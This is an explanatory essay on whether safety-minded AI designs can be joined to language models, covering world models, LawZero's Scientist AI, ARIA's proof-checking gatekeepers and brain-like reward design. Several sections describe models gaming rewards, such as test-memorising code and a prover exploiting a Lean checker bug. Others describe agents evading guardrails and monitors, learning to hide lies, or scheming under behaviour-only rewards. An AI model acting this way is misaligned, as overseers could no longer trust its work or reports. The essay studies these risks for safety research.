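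All four tests measure whether the answers are right. None measures honesty or ease of oversight, and there is little reason to expect a gain in either, because the combined model still produces text in the usual way, with no step at which a person could review the predicted consequences of a plan. These hybrids keep only the capability because the part they borrow never had the safety property. The gains come from fine-tuning on a few narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence that JEPA objectives would help at the frontier. They are better evidence that the borrowing is easy, since a leading critic of language models and his colleagues did it by adding one term to the training formula.

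Google DeepMind has instead used a world model to give agents a place to practise. Its Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a three-dimensional environment from a text description and lets a person or an AI agent move around in it. SIMA 2, announced that November, is an agent built on Google's Gemini language model that follows instructions in video games and other virtual worlds. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 could act sensibly in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated, and could get better at completing tasks by practising there. Testers could use the same simulator for safety, by putting an agent through a simulated emergency before letting it near a real one, but the commercial reward for practice is much larger.

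Language models also have weaknesses that a world model might repair. 蒋 describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. The model gave reasonable routes but did badly when asked for detours, apparently because it had learned descriptions of journeys without a usable map. A laboratory with that problem has good reason to add a map to its language model rather than abandon the model.

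A hybrid could still keep LeCun's safety property. A language model could propose actions, a world model could forecast their results, and a guardrail could reject bad actions before they were taken. The check would slow the system down and block some profitable actions, but some buyers, such as a chemical plant or a hospital, will pay for it.

Much of this research will be available to language-model developers, since AMI Labs says it wants to work with academic researchers through open publications and open source, but it is less clear what they will get. 蒋 reports that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has complained that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that researchers don't know which parts of the world such a model should represent.

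### How Scientist AI separates truth from talk

LeCun's safety property comes from the planner, while Bengio has tried to build his into the training, which should make it harder to leave out.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent while having limited affordances and goal-directedness. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true.

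A language model trained on human text learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes, flattery and lies. LawZero wants to use much the same text but label it first, a process it calls contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go into the training data as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a communication act, a record of who said something and when. For example, the training data includes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed the Earth accelerates upwards, rather than the claim itself as a fact.

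The predictor then has to explain why people said what they said. A second component, the explainer, proposes hidden facts that might explain each record. When a record says that somebody claimed X, one of the proposals must be that X is true. This trains the predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in fields where almost all the data is people's statements.

An invented example shows how statements can be used as evidence. Suppose a new drug has an even chance of working. Its manufacturer announces that it works, which it would do with 95% probability if the drug worked and 80% if it did not. The announcement raises the probability that the drug works only to 54%. Then an independent laboratory reports success, which would happen 80% of the time if the drug worked and 10% if it did not. This raises the probability to about 90%. A thousand more announcements from the manufacturer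 should hardly change the probability, because they all have the same explanation. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with broad assumptions and updating on all the data in this way. No computer could calculate it exactly for every statement, so LawZero would train a neural network to approximate it.

The other main idea deals with predictions that change the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who must also forecast the result. The footballer can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting defeat and then playing badly. A predictor could learn to do something similar if developers release its answers and then reward it for accuracy. LawZero therefore requires consequence invariance, which means that training may never reward or select a predictor because of what its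 answers cause. The predictor learns from a fixed set of past data. Developers may add later events to the data for a future model, but may not use them to choose between versions of the current one.

The predictor can still forecast consequences when asked, and its guardrail depends on this. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to compare the likelihood of harm if the user receives it with the likelihood if the user receives nothing. If the answer would add too much risk, the software withholds it.

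### The July 2026 safety case

A predictor trained this way might still turn out dangerous by accident, because training can produce many different networks that score equally well. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument that this is very unlikely. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount, and prove that at every stage of training

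chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose networks were drawn at random before any training and sorted into bands by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

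Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards consequences and so does not push toward the dangerous networks.

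The chatbot calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. The real figure could be vastly larger, because one fault can cause many errors at once. A network that generally underrates harms that build up slowly might misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one network in a million had that fault, *R* would be about one in a million, which is reassuring but far larger than 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a technical version of this problem, in which the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training score.

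The proof is short and requires only that *C* be finite. The result is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either of them directly. Researchers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The safety case also depends on several conditions that a real system would have to meet:

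- **Someone must build the labelling process.** Bengio and colleagues specify what it has to achieve but do not supply an algorithm.
- **The data must reveal the danger.** The theorem judges harm by the ideal posterior, so if the data gives no hint that something is harmful, a predictor that allows it does not count as dangerous.
- **Small risks must not add up.** If each answer may raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, a thousand answers could raise them by 10, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. Developers need a limit for the whole deployment as well as for each answer.
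- **Saying nothing must be the safe choice.** This is reasonable for a question about toxins but less so for a system that is halfway through landing an aircraft.

The argument covers hidden goals in a single predictor, but not misuse of an honest predictor, isolated honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor. For readers who doubt that *C* is small, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior and is then as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result does not cover the period before the predictor gets close to the posterior, which the main theorem was meant to address.

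Critics had already objected to the line between predictors and agents. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter pointed out that a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once someone calls its outputs moves. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to cure it. The guardrail partially answers the cancer example, since it can withhold an answer that is likely to lead to harm. The chess example is harder to answer, and Bengio and colleagues don't really address it. They accept that a system containing the predictor may be an agent, and claim only that the predictor has no goals of its own.

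### From guardrail to agent

Scientist AI has much in common with today's language models. Bengio told Wiblin that it can reuse transformers (the type of network those models use), the usual training algorithm, much of the same text, and existing advances in memory and scaling. The main changes are to the objective and the format of the data.

An honest predictor may contain a language model. Bengio and colleagues describe how one could, in principle, recover next-word prediction from the predictor by asking, for each possible next word, how likely the document is to continue with that word. These are the probabilities a language model would have produced, and a program can sample from them to write text. They offer this as a reason to think that their method loses no ability, but have not tested it. Text written this way would again imitate people, including their aims and deceptions, and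 anyone with full access to the predictor could generate it.

LawZero's first use for the predictor is less worrying. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. The predictor would estimate the risk that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if that risk was too high. LawZero also hopes to build its methods into models from companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere, and may eventually offer a rival to ChatGPT and Claude. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), the first working products are expected in 2027.

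LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes building agents from the predictor as a direction of current research. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe, and the agent would take the best one. Bengio expects to prove similar guarantees for such an agent. He also sees an advantage in using one model both to choose actions and to check them, because training an agent jointly with its guardrail gives it no incentive to learn to fool the guardrail.

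The same predictor chooses actions and checks them, so if it underestimates a danger when choosing, it will also underestimate it when checking. The arrangement also has the same problem as LeCun's planner, because an agent that searches for actions that score well on a goal and a definition of harm will tend to find the places where either is wrong. Bengio and colleagues say that their definition of harm doesn't need to be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, but this agent would also use it to choose actions. The guarantee for agents will have to address the search for such errors, which the July 2026 argument for the predictor does not.

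### What developers could leave out

Bengio hopes that easy adoption will spread the safety property. A laboratory wouldn't need new chips or a new architecture, and if honesty and accuracy come from the same training, as he believes, a company that wanted the more accurate predictor would also get the honest one. A separate guardrail could spread even faster, since companies could buy it without changing their models. LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

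The less hopeful reading is that developers will take what improves prediction and leave out what restricts its use. The design comes apart fairly easily:

| Part of the design | What it does for safety | What a developer after capability might do |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled training data | Separates facts from what people say | Keep it if it improves accuracy |
| Training to estimate truth | Makes answers honest and calibrated | Keep it as the first stage of training |
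| No reward for consequences | Gives the model no reason to steer events | Add reinforcement learning on real tasks |
| Guardrail | Withholds dangerous answers and actions | Loosen it or switch it off |

The promised gain in capability comes from the top two rows. The bottom two are disadvantages for the developer. Laboratories could replace today's training on text with Bengio's method and keep the reinforcement learning that follows. That would break consequence invariance, and the safety case would no longer apply. With an agent, removing the safety condition could be as simple as deleting "while remaining safe" from the question.

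Even a stripped version might be an improvement, because a model that started as an honest predictor may keep some of its honesty through reinforcement learning, whereas present models start as imitators. Nobody has shown whether it would. Besides training small models from scratch, LawZero plans to fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. This is the cheapest route to a hybrid, and it could quickly show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. But the safety case assumes a predictor that did not begin as a language model, so this route gives up the mathematical guarantee before any company gets involved.

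The separate guardrail seems more likely to keep the safety property. Its customers would be buying it for safety, so they would have little reason to remove what makes it safe. It could still speed up language models indirectly. Patriquin cites a RAND report from March 2026 on how investment in AI trust could pay for itself by encouraging more people and companies to use AI. A reliable guardrail would make each agent safer but would probably also put many more agents to work, so the total risk would fall only if the added safety outweighed the increase in use.

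An extra stage in LawZero's planned comparison of small models would help decide between the two readings for the agent. After training a Scientist AI and its ordinary counterpart, researchers could give both the same reinforcement learning and measure ability and honesty again. If the Scientist AI stayed more honest, that would be some reason to expect careless adopters to spread the benefit. If it kept an advantage in ability but became as deceptive as the other model, publishing the recipe would mainly help laboratories build stronger versions of the models they already have.

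## Whether formal agents and proof tools can be joined to language models

LawZero's safety case depends on how developers train the predictor, so a laboratory that changes the training loses the guarantee. By contrast, anyone can check a mathematical proof without knowing what produced it, so the language model that supplies it need not be trustworthy. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, based a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, on this idea. By mid-2026 the agency had abandoned much of the plan.

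### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that an ordinary test proves there is a problem if it turns up dangerous behaviour, but a clean result is weak evidence about prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the chance of harm that would hold across a class of situations, including ones no tester had thought of.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts such a system needs: a mathematical world model, a safety specification that defines which effects people will accept, and a verifier. The verifier supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

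Suppose an AI system runs the batteries on an electricity grid and is about to discharge one of them. The world model predicts the range of demand over the next hour and how the power lines will respond. The specification might allow the action only if it raises the chance of a blackout by less than one in a million, compared with doing nothing. The system has to submit a proof of this along with the action. If the proof passes, the gatekeeper allows the action. Otherwise, control passes to a backup controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

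The proof applies only to the model of the power grid. If that model leaves out how ice brings down power lines, the proof is still valid, but ice may still cause a blackout. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

Dalrymple planned from the start to use language models rather than replace them. Frontier models would help human experts write the world model and would do the difficult search for proofs. With further training, a frontier model would also become the controller whose behaviour the proofs covered. The design was meant to keep the safety property because this powerful model could affect the world only through the gatekeeper.

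Dalrymple organised the work around three objections he expected from sceptics. The first was that nobody can specify safety in the real world, so one group would build tools for doing it. The second was that a controller with a proof could not compete with an ordinary one, so a machine-learning team would train one that performed better. The third was that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway, so other teams would get an organisation to use the new kind for real work.

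The larger aim was political. Dalrymple guessed that people expected this route to take 30 years and to yield about 3% of the profit from unconstrained AI in the meantime. No country would agree to wait on those terms. Under the assumptions of Dalrymple's simplified game, persuading people that it would take 13 years and yield 6% would make cooperation rational for each player, as long as the others cooperated too. This resembles Demski's argument about cheap alternatives, with governments deciding whether to switch.

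ARIA planned to guard the machine-learning work closely. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single British non-profit and barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly. The winner would have to work in a secure environment, with measures to stop leaks of trained models or "concrete algorithmic ideas". A board with a duty to humanity would decide what to release.

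### The change of course

Applications closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never chose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that frontier models had exceeded expectations for a year and that general models would probably soon have many of the abilities the specialised team was meant to develop. Dalrymple told colleagues that they would more likely than not select nobody, and the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

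This was a judgement about how much ARIA could speed up progress beyond what would happen without it, and the later progress of general models supports it. But ARIA also gave up its main experiment on whether a controller with a proof can outperform one without. Greenblatt doubted that safer paradigms could be made competitive, and the programme no longer has a team assigned to test this.

Nora Ammann, who took over as director while Dalrymple became technical adviser, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reported that the £18 million had gone to the tools instead. A second reason for the change, she wrote, was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to damage. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled the next round of projects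 on physical systems such as power grids. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they had. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

Ammann still describes gatekeeper systems, in which a monitor watches the main controller and can hand control to a backup, with a proof about how the three behave together. But the gatekeeper is now one possible use of the tools, and the programme no longer depends on the world agreeing to it.

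ARIA will release the tools as open source, and Dalrymple said in the November interview that he wanted frontier laboratories to use them "to advance formal reasoning capabilities". Laboratories are always looking for hard new tasks to train their models on, and the toolkit would supply some, with worked examples such as proving that a firewall is secure. Dalrymple called this a "win-win" because models trained on these tasks would get better at proofs, and better models would make the toolkit more useful to everyone who needs secure software.

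Five months earlier, ARIA had planned to keep algorithmic ideas from leaking. This is only a partial reversal, because the secret work was on training methods and the open work is on tools. The argument still has a weakness. If laboratories would soon have had these abilities anyway, the toolkit does little harm by helping them but also little good that way, and if it does help them substantially, ARIA is advancing the frontier. The argument is strongest if the toolkit changes what laboratories train their models to do more than how fast they progress, for instance by shifting effort from code that passes tests to code with a proof. Nobody has measured either effect.

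### How a proof becomes a reward

Much of this work uses Lean, a language in which people can write a mathematical statement so precisely that a computer can check every step of its proof. The checking is the job of the kernel, a small program at Lean's core. Developers can train a language model with it as follows:

1. A person or another model writes down in Lean what has to be true.
2. The language model makes several attempts, each consisting of a proof or of a program with a proof about it.
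3. The kernel accepts or rejects each attempt.
4. The training procedure gives 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, then adjusts the model so that the successful attempts become more likely.

Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the larger of two non-negative whole numbers, *a* and *b*. The specification requires the answer to be at least *a* and at least *b* for every possible pair. Three ordinary tests also check that 3 and 5 give 5, 7 and 2 give 7, and 4 and 4 give 4. A common way to do step 4 is to compare each reward with the group's average, which here is 0.5.

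| Attempt | Tests passed | Kernel | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the three test answers and returns 0 for anything else | 3 of 3 | Rejects | −0.5 |
| Returns *b* if *a* < *b*, otherwise *a*, with a gap in the proof | 3 of 3 | Rejects | −0.5 |
| The same program with a complete proof | 3 of 3 | Accepts | +0.5 |
| Returns *a* + *b*, with a complete proof | 0 of 3 | Accepts | +0.5 |

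A grader that only ran the tests would have given the first attempt full marks. Models trained against tests learn such tricks, which researchers call reward hacking. The kernel rejects the trick because a proof has to cover every pair of numbers, and the program returns 0 for the inputs 1 and 4. This is why Dalrymple said that feedback from a kernel is much harder to hack.

The last attempt exposes a fault in the specification. It returns the sum of the two inputs, which is never smaller than either because neither is negative. The proof is therefore correct, and training would teach the model to add when someone asks for the larger number. The specification should also have required the answer to be one of the two inputs. With that condition added, the kernel rejects the sum, and only the third attempt earns a reward.

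Real specifications often have faults like this. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks of roughly 10,000 Lean problems from five widely used test sets and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these a program could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample. Many problems appear in several variants, so these are not error rates. One test set had contradictory assumptions, from which any statement can be proved.

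The software around the kernel can also fail. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a command called "apply?" report success although the kernel had not properly checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese model trained by reinforcement learning, to this bug. They concluded that such models will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter evaluator. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level. A proof checker is a far better reward than a set of tests, but a laboratory still has to prevent the model it is training from exploiting flaws in the checker.

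### What language models have gained

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The team started with a 3-billion-parameter network and trained it to predict code and mathematical text, much as developers train any language model. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The main stage of training required far more problems than people had formalised, so the team used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Gemini produced several versions of many problems, for a total of about 80 million.

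AlphaProof was trained by trying to prove or disprove mathematical statements, with Lean checking its work. It lost a point for every step, which encouraged short proofs. As training went on, it solved more problems from tests it had never seen, so it was not just memorising. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached the standard of a silver medal, though it needed days of computing and contestants have only hours. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof could generate variants of the problem and train on those before trying again. This raised its success rate on two sets of held-out problems 15 percentage points above what a long search achieved.

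Gemini mistranslated some of the problems, but this hardly mattered for training. Hubert and colleagues point out that a mistranslated statement is still valid mathematics to prove or disprove, so the model can learn from it. For safety, a mistranslated specification defeats the purpose of the proof, which then guarantees the wrong thing. A laboratory that only wants a more capable model can therefore skip the most laborious part of formal verification, which is making sure the specification means what people intended.

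Simple feedback is enough to improve a prover. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that rewarding only success or failure raised a 7-billion-parameter prover's score from 63.1% to 68.4%. Two more elaborate rewards, one for the kind of reasoning steps the model chose and one for how much progress each step made, did slightly worse.

Language models are now being joined to proof tools to verify software, as they were earlier in mathematics. People needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) cites a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The letter also describes a team that used a general-purpose model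 to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, then proved that a faster version was equivalent.

ARIA wants its toolkit to go much further. Ammann points out that developers designed today's proof software for human users, and plans to rebuild it for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. These agents might produce proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Each agent would work on its own copy of the project so that none has to wait for the others, and a small human team would steer and audit all of them.

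AlphaProof and the Leanabell experiment show that training on a checker's verdicts makes a model better at proofs. The zlib project used a model with no special training for proofs, so it shows how much an ordinary model gains from being able to try something, read the checker's error message and try again. None of these results shows whether a model that gets better at proofs also gets better at planning, persuasion or anything else that would make it more dangerous. Joining the two paradigms adds less risk if the skill stays within mathematics and code than if it spreads.

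### Which guarantee survives

A sound proof checker won't accept a false theorem, however deceptive the language model that wrote the proof. Joining the two doesn't weaken this guarantee, because it doesn't depend on the model. A hospital could, for example, run verified software written by an untrusted model.

The accepted theorem may still cover less than its users suppose. The statement about zlib, taken alone, would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged. It doesn't cover speed or memory either. A harmful model would search for whatever the specification left out. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and their assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme funds research on helping people do this, including ways to point out hidden assumptions and edge cases.

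Proofs about a model's output don't cover how the model will behave later. A laboratory can train a model on a million proofs and then give it a web browser and a company's bank account, and no theorem covers what it does with them. The original design put a gatekeeper between the model and those actions, but the revised one lets anyone use the toolkit to train a model and then deploy it without a gatekeeper. Ammann lists how much the programme can get out of AI agents as an open question, since this still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

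Proof rewards might improve the model's character a little. Models that earn rewards by cheating on tests may learn that cheating works, and they have fewer chances to learn this when the reward is hard to cheat. But the DeepSeek case shows that a model can learn it from a proof checker too, and laboratories would presumably keep using weaker rewards for tasks that nobody can formalise.

Verified containment looks more promising. ARIA funds cybersecurity projects that include work on containing AI agents. If engineers could prove that the software around an agent never lets it open a network connection, the proof would hold whatever the agent tried, as long as the hardware behaved as assumed. This would recover part of the gatekeeper's protection without a mathematical definition of harm. It would not limit the damage an agent could do with the access its users deliberately give it, and for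 a useful agent that damage may be great.

The programme has produced two kinds of hybrid. In the first, a proof checker supplies rewards for training a language model, which makes the model more capable but leaves it just as unpredictable. In the second, the checker is used to verify finished software or contain an agent, which keeps a real but narrow safety property. A laboratory can build the first without the second, although customers who buy software have their own reasons to want the proofs.

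### Infra-Bayesianism

A proof tool can check the work of any model. Infra-Bayesianism is about how the agent itself should reason, so joining it to a language model is harder. An infra-Bayesian agent may have only a set *S* of possible probability distributions, with no view about which is right. In the simplest version of the theory it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

min<sub>P ∈ S</sub> E<sub>P</sub>[*U*(*a*)],

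where *U* measures how good the result is and E<sub>P</sub> is its average under the distribution *P*. The agent judges each action by the least favourable distribution in the set.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross an old bridge or take a detour. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −20 if it collapses, while the detour is worth 2. The robot has only a range for the chance that the bridge holds, from 60% to 95%. In the worst case, 60%, crossing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the robot takes the detour. A robot that used the midpoint, 77.5%, would value crossing at 3.25 and cross.

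In the 2025 discussion of Demski's proposal, one participant expected a competitive version to end up as extra caution in the training of language-model agents, and gave two reasons. Training on text already produces a network that learns patterns from whatever it is reading, and the participant couldn't see what infra-Bayesianism would add. Many mathematical results about learning agents also assume an environment without traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from, but the real world is full of them. The participant admitted that this view might reflect a lack of imagination, and did not intend it as a criticism of the theory.

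Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician who leads work on infra-Bayesianism, replied that a safer language-model agent was not usually a viable route to aligned AI. Kosoy argued that people first need a theory of agents, because without one they can't be confident about which approaches are promising. Kosoy compared the goal to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems, and to computational complexity theory, which is useful even though its central conjectures remain unproved. Kosoy declined to speculate in public about rough implementations because Kosoy considered the ideas hazardous to spread. The other participant doubted that anyone could complete such a theory soon, but agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory.

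Much of the disagreement is about how much time there is. Kosoy thought that no method was likely to reduce the danger much within two years, and that the world more likely than not had over fifteen, so it made sense to finish the theory before worrying about products. The other participant was considering whether companies might adopt the theory within about two years, and in that time, borrowing some of its caution may be all anyone can do. Progress since then has made fifteen years look optimistic, though AI that can prove theorems might also finish the theory much sooner than people could.

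If the borrowed version arrives first, its safety property will be easy to remove, because a developer could turn the cautious robot into the bold one by replacing the worst case with an average. Developers would have a reason to do this, since caution costs money whenever the bridge would have held. The safety property might be harder to remove if the theory were built into a proof tool. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", now closed, among the projects on the programme's mathematical foundations, and Ammann wants the programme's modelling language to handle this kind of uncertainty. A proof about the robot would then have to hold for every probability from 60% to 95%. To ignore the lower end, a developer would have to change the specification, and an auditor could see the change.

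## Whether brain-like learning can be joined to language models

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, works on making brain-like AI safe. Unlike LeCun and Bengio, who want the world to adopt their designs, he hopes nobody builds brain-like AI soon. He expects other people to discover how the brain learns, or to reinvent something similar, and by then he wants to have a way to shape the resulting system's motives. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that determines what is worth learning.

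### The learner and its drives

The learning subsystem, as Byrnes calls it, includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala, and takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. In his account, its output is more or less random at first and becomes useful through experience, as an artificial neural network's does. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds innate reflexes and drives and the circuits that send rewards and punishments to the learning subsystem. Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning subsystems, but squirrels get rewards for burying nuts and people get them for winning other people's respect.

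An essay in the magazine Asterisk reviews the evidence on this theory. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem of the mouse contain a disproportionate share of its brain cell types. We would expect this if steering uses many special-purpose circuits and learning uses a few general ones. But it doesn't show that the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, lists Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists among those who would disagree that it does. They think the cortex contains innate modules. If they are right, some human motives may be built into the cortex, and a copy of the hypothalamus would leave out those motives.

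Anyone who discovers the cortex's learning algorithm will have a general-purpose learner that pursues whatever reward its owner specifies. Understanding the steering circuits may provide a way to make such a learner care about people.

The hardest thing to explain is how fixed circuits can reward something they can't recognise. A person feels ashamed after blundering in front of an admired scientist, but nobody is born with a detector for scientists. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. With spiders, they would work like this:

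1. An innate visual circuit detects something small and dark rushing towards the body. It triggers a flinch and a negative reward.
2. A predictor receives the learner's activity from just before each flinch and adjusts itself to predict the next one.
3. The learner has meanwhile formed a concept of spiders, and the predictor comes to rely on the neurons that represent it.
4. Someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The concept becomes active, the predictor signals a flinch, and the negative reward arrives although no spider is in view.

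In a toy version, each encounter closes half the gap between the prediction and 1, so the spider concept's prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Byrnes suspects there are hundreds or thousands of such predictors, and that shame, pride and sympathy depend on them. Most of this is untested. The Asterisk essay suggests that testing it would take some very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

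### The case for studying drives first

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that researchers should work out the brain's steering subsystem before the cortex, ideally by a very long time. If they work out the cortex first, people will have a powerful learner, and perhaps a wish to make it compassionate, without knowing how. Neuroscience is currently working on the cortex first. Byrnes estimates that almost all the best researchers with a knack for algorithms study the learning parts of the brain, which he also thinks are easier to understand.

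AI research has a similar imbalance. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably contain only a few paragraphs on what to reward, with the rest on how to maximise the reward.

He uses lying to show why choosing a reward is difficult. Developers can punish only the lies they detect. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 2 for an undetected lie and −5 for a detected one, and supervisors catch 30% of its lies. The average reward for lying is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1, so the agent does slightly better by being honest. If it learns to hide its lies and supervisors catch only 10%, the average rises to 1.3, and further training will strengthen the habit of lying carefully.

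Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that nearly all rewards in the technical literature are behaviorist and will eventually produce agents that scheme, acting cooperatively while looking for a chance to do something terrible. Human social rewards seem to depend partly on what a person is thinking, which is why someone can feel guilty about a lie that nobody has discovered. If an AI's reward also depended on its thoughts, it might lose 5 points for every lie it knew it was telling.

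But the thought-reader would be a trained predictor and would make errors. Byrnes warns that training tends to fit an agent's desires to its reward so closely that the agent exploits the reward's mistakes. The agent could presumably learn to deceive people in ways the predictor misses.

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes names imitating human social instincts as one of two rough plans. He thinks both have severe problems that may have no solution. He worries most that the instincts may produce decent behaviour only in beings that think at human speed, live in a human society and can't overpower everybody else. A very fast AI that can copy itself meets none of these conditions.

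### Whether the two halves come apart

Thought Assessors take their input from the learner, so nobody can study human-like rewards entirely apart from it. Adam Marblestone, who heads the science organisation Convergent Research, discussed this with Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025). Podcasts and famous AI researchers did not exist when human brains evolved, so a reward that responds to them has to use information the brain has learned. Still, someone designing such a reward needs to know how to find the learner's concepts, and may not need to know how the learner acquired them.

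This makes language models a possible test bed. They already have concepts of lying and of other people's distress, and researchers can record their internal activity. A team could train a predictor on that activity, feed its output into the reward, and see whether the model becomes more honest or just harder to read. If this worked, the hybrid would keep the safety property without anyone having to reproduce the cortex. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thought Byrnes's analysis was relevant to language models in any case, because reinforcement plays a growing part in their training and researchers rarely compare alternative rewards.

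Reward research can also make agents more capable, depending on which drive it studies. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would need curiosity to become intelligent at all, and probably an innate tendency to pay attention to things like human speech. Work on those drives is therefore capability research. He thinks a competent researcher might get them right after a couple of tries.

He puts compassion and guilt in a different category, because high-functioning sociopaths can understand science and carry out elaborate plans without the usual social instincts. Research on compassion should therefore add little capability, which is a good reason to think it is safe, but also a reason to expect developers to leave compassion out. If a callous agent can do the same work, a company gains nothing commercially by adding a conscience, and an agent with a conscience may refuse some profitable jobs.

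Marblestone suspects that much of the brain's advantage over AI lies in a large set of specific training signals that switch on at different stages of development and amount to a built-in curriculum. If so, the steering subsystem contains much of what companies want from the brain, and reward research looks riskier because a detailed account of that subsystem could help them build agents that learn from much less data. Byrnes thinks the advantage lies mainly in the cortex. Patel wondered whether it might lie in how the brain represents sights and sounds, and Marblestone replied that these questions are too entangled to settle with what is known now.

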